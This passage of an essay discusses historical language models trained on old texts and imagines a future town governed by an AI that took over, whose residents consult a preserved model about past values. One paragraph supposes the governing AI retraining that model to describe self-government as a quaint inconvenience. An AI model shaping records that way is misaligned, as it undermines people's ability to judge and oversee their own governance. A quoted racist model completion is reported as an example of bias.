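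Even a model of doubtful accuracy can shift people's baselines. In their main experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk with either Talkie or a modern model and predict its moral judgements. Beforehand, both groups thought that people 100 years ago had cared more about being kind, honest and good than people do today. After talking with Talkie, participants lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and they no longer saw a moral decline. Among those who talked with the modern model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

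Participants often asked Talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where its answers were most likely to shock them, and those answers may have lowered their opinion of people's kindness in general. They also knew they were talking to a historical model, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes after the conversation. Still, one short conversation corrected, or perhaps overcorrected, a nostalgic belief. Different questions might have made the same people nostalgic.

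### What does a person owe to neighbours?

Suppose the founders train a model on everything written up to the year before the AI takes over. A resident born 150 years later has never needed her neighbours, because the AI sends a nurse when she is ill and lends her any tool she wants. She asks the model what a person owes to the people next door.

It replies that you sit with them when they are sick, return what you borrow, and speak up at the meeting if a road would take their orchard. A model can give a different answer each time, so she asks 200 times. Help in illness comes up in 150 answers, and speaking up at meetings in 30 (these figures are invented). How much she has learned depends on what she wants to claim:

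| Claim | Do the answers support it? |
|---|---|
| People wrote that neighbours should help each other in illness | Yes, once she has found some of the original texts |
| Most writers took this duty for granted | Partly, if the answer stays the same when she asks for different kinds of speaker |
| Three-quarters of people believed in it | No, because 150 out of 200 is a share of answers, not of people |
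| People really did sit with sick neighbours | No, she would need diaries, time-use records or something similar |
| She should do it too | No |

The kind of text a model learns from also matters. Talkie learned to converse partly from etiquette manuals, which taught manners that many of their readers lacked. If the founders' model had learned from similar books, its answer would describe good manners better than ordinary life.

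The resident could also look for change over time. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how its probability varies with the date, nationality or genre that a model is given, though they think no current model is good enough for this. With a series of models trained on texts up to different dates, she could test the sentence "A good neighbour speaks up for you at the meeting". If it became steadily less probable in later models, writers had probably moved away from the idea, and she would know roughly which period's texts to read first.

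The model would be most useful to her if she had lost the concept of a choice that belongs to the town. She could ask why anybody would speak up for an orchard that wasn't theirs, then object to the answer and ask again, which she can't do with meeting minutes. She could also ask what "decide" used to mean. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about words whose meanings had changed, it described a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle, the older sense. But it also defined a wheel as a disk turned by a locomotive, and someone who had never seen a cart might have believed it.

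The model's answers would also mix the good values of the people who wrote its training texts with their bad ones. Yakura and colleagues had Talkie complete a sentence about marriage between people of different races, and the answer they used called such marriages unsuccessful because racial differences were "hostile to harmony". The wording was as matter-of-fact as advice to visit the sick might be. The resident would have to decide for herself which of her ancestors' values were worth recovering.

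### Today's texts would be the archive

For that resident, people living now would be the earlier generation. She would have some advantages over anyone studying 1913. Far more people can write today, and they leave posts, reviews and messages about ordinary life, which a Victorian farmhand could not. But many of the most revealing messages are private, and a growing share of public text comes from AI models, so a model trained on all of it would partly reflect the habits of earlier chatbots.

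The founders would also need to finish the model's conversational training before handing over power, and store the finished model with the protected records. If they left that training for later, the governing AI might end up judging which answers are good. An AI that gave too little weight to self-government could then train the historical model to talk about town meetings as a quaint inconvenience, even if nobody had altered the original texts.

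The founders could also test the model by asking the people it is supposed to represent, which is impossible for a model of 1913. A few thousand residents, chosen by lottery so that cleaners and farm workers took part as well as professors, could question the model about their own values and mark its answers. Their corrections would show later readers where it was wrong. If a night nurse said that people on her street would sit with a sick neighbour without waiting to be asked, the founders could keep her comment next to the model's answer.
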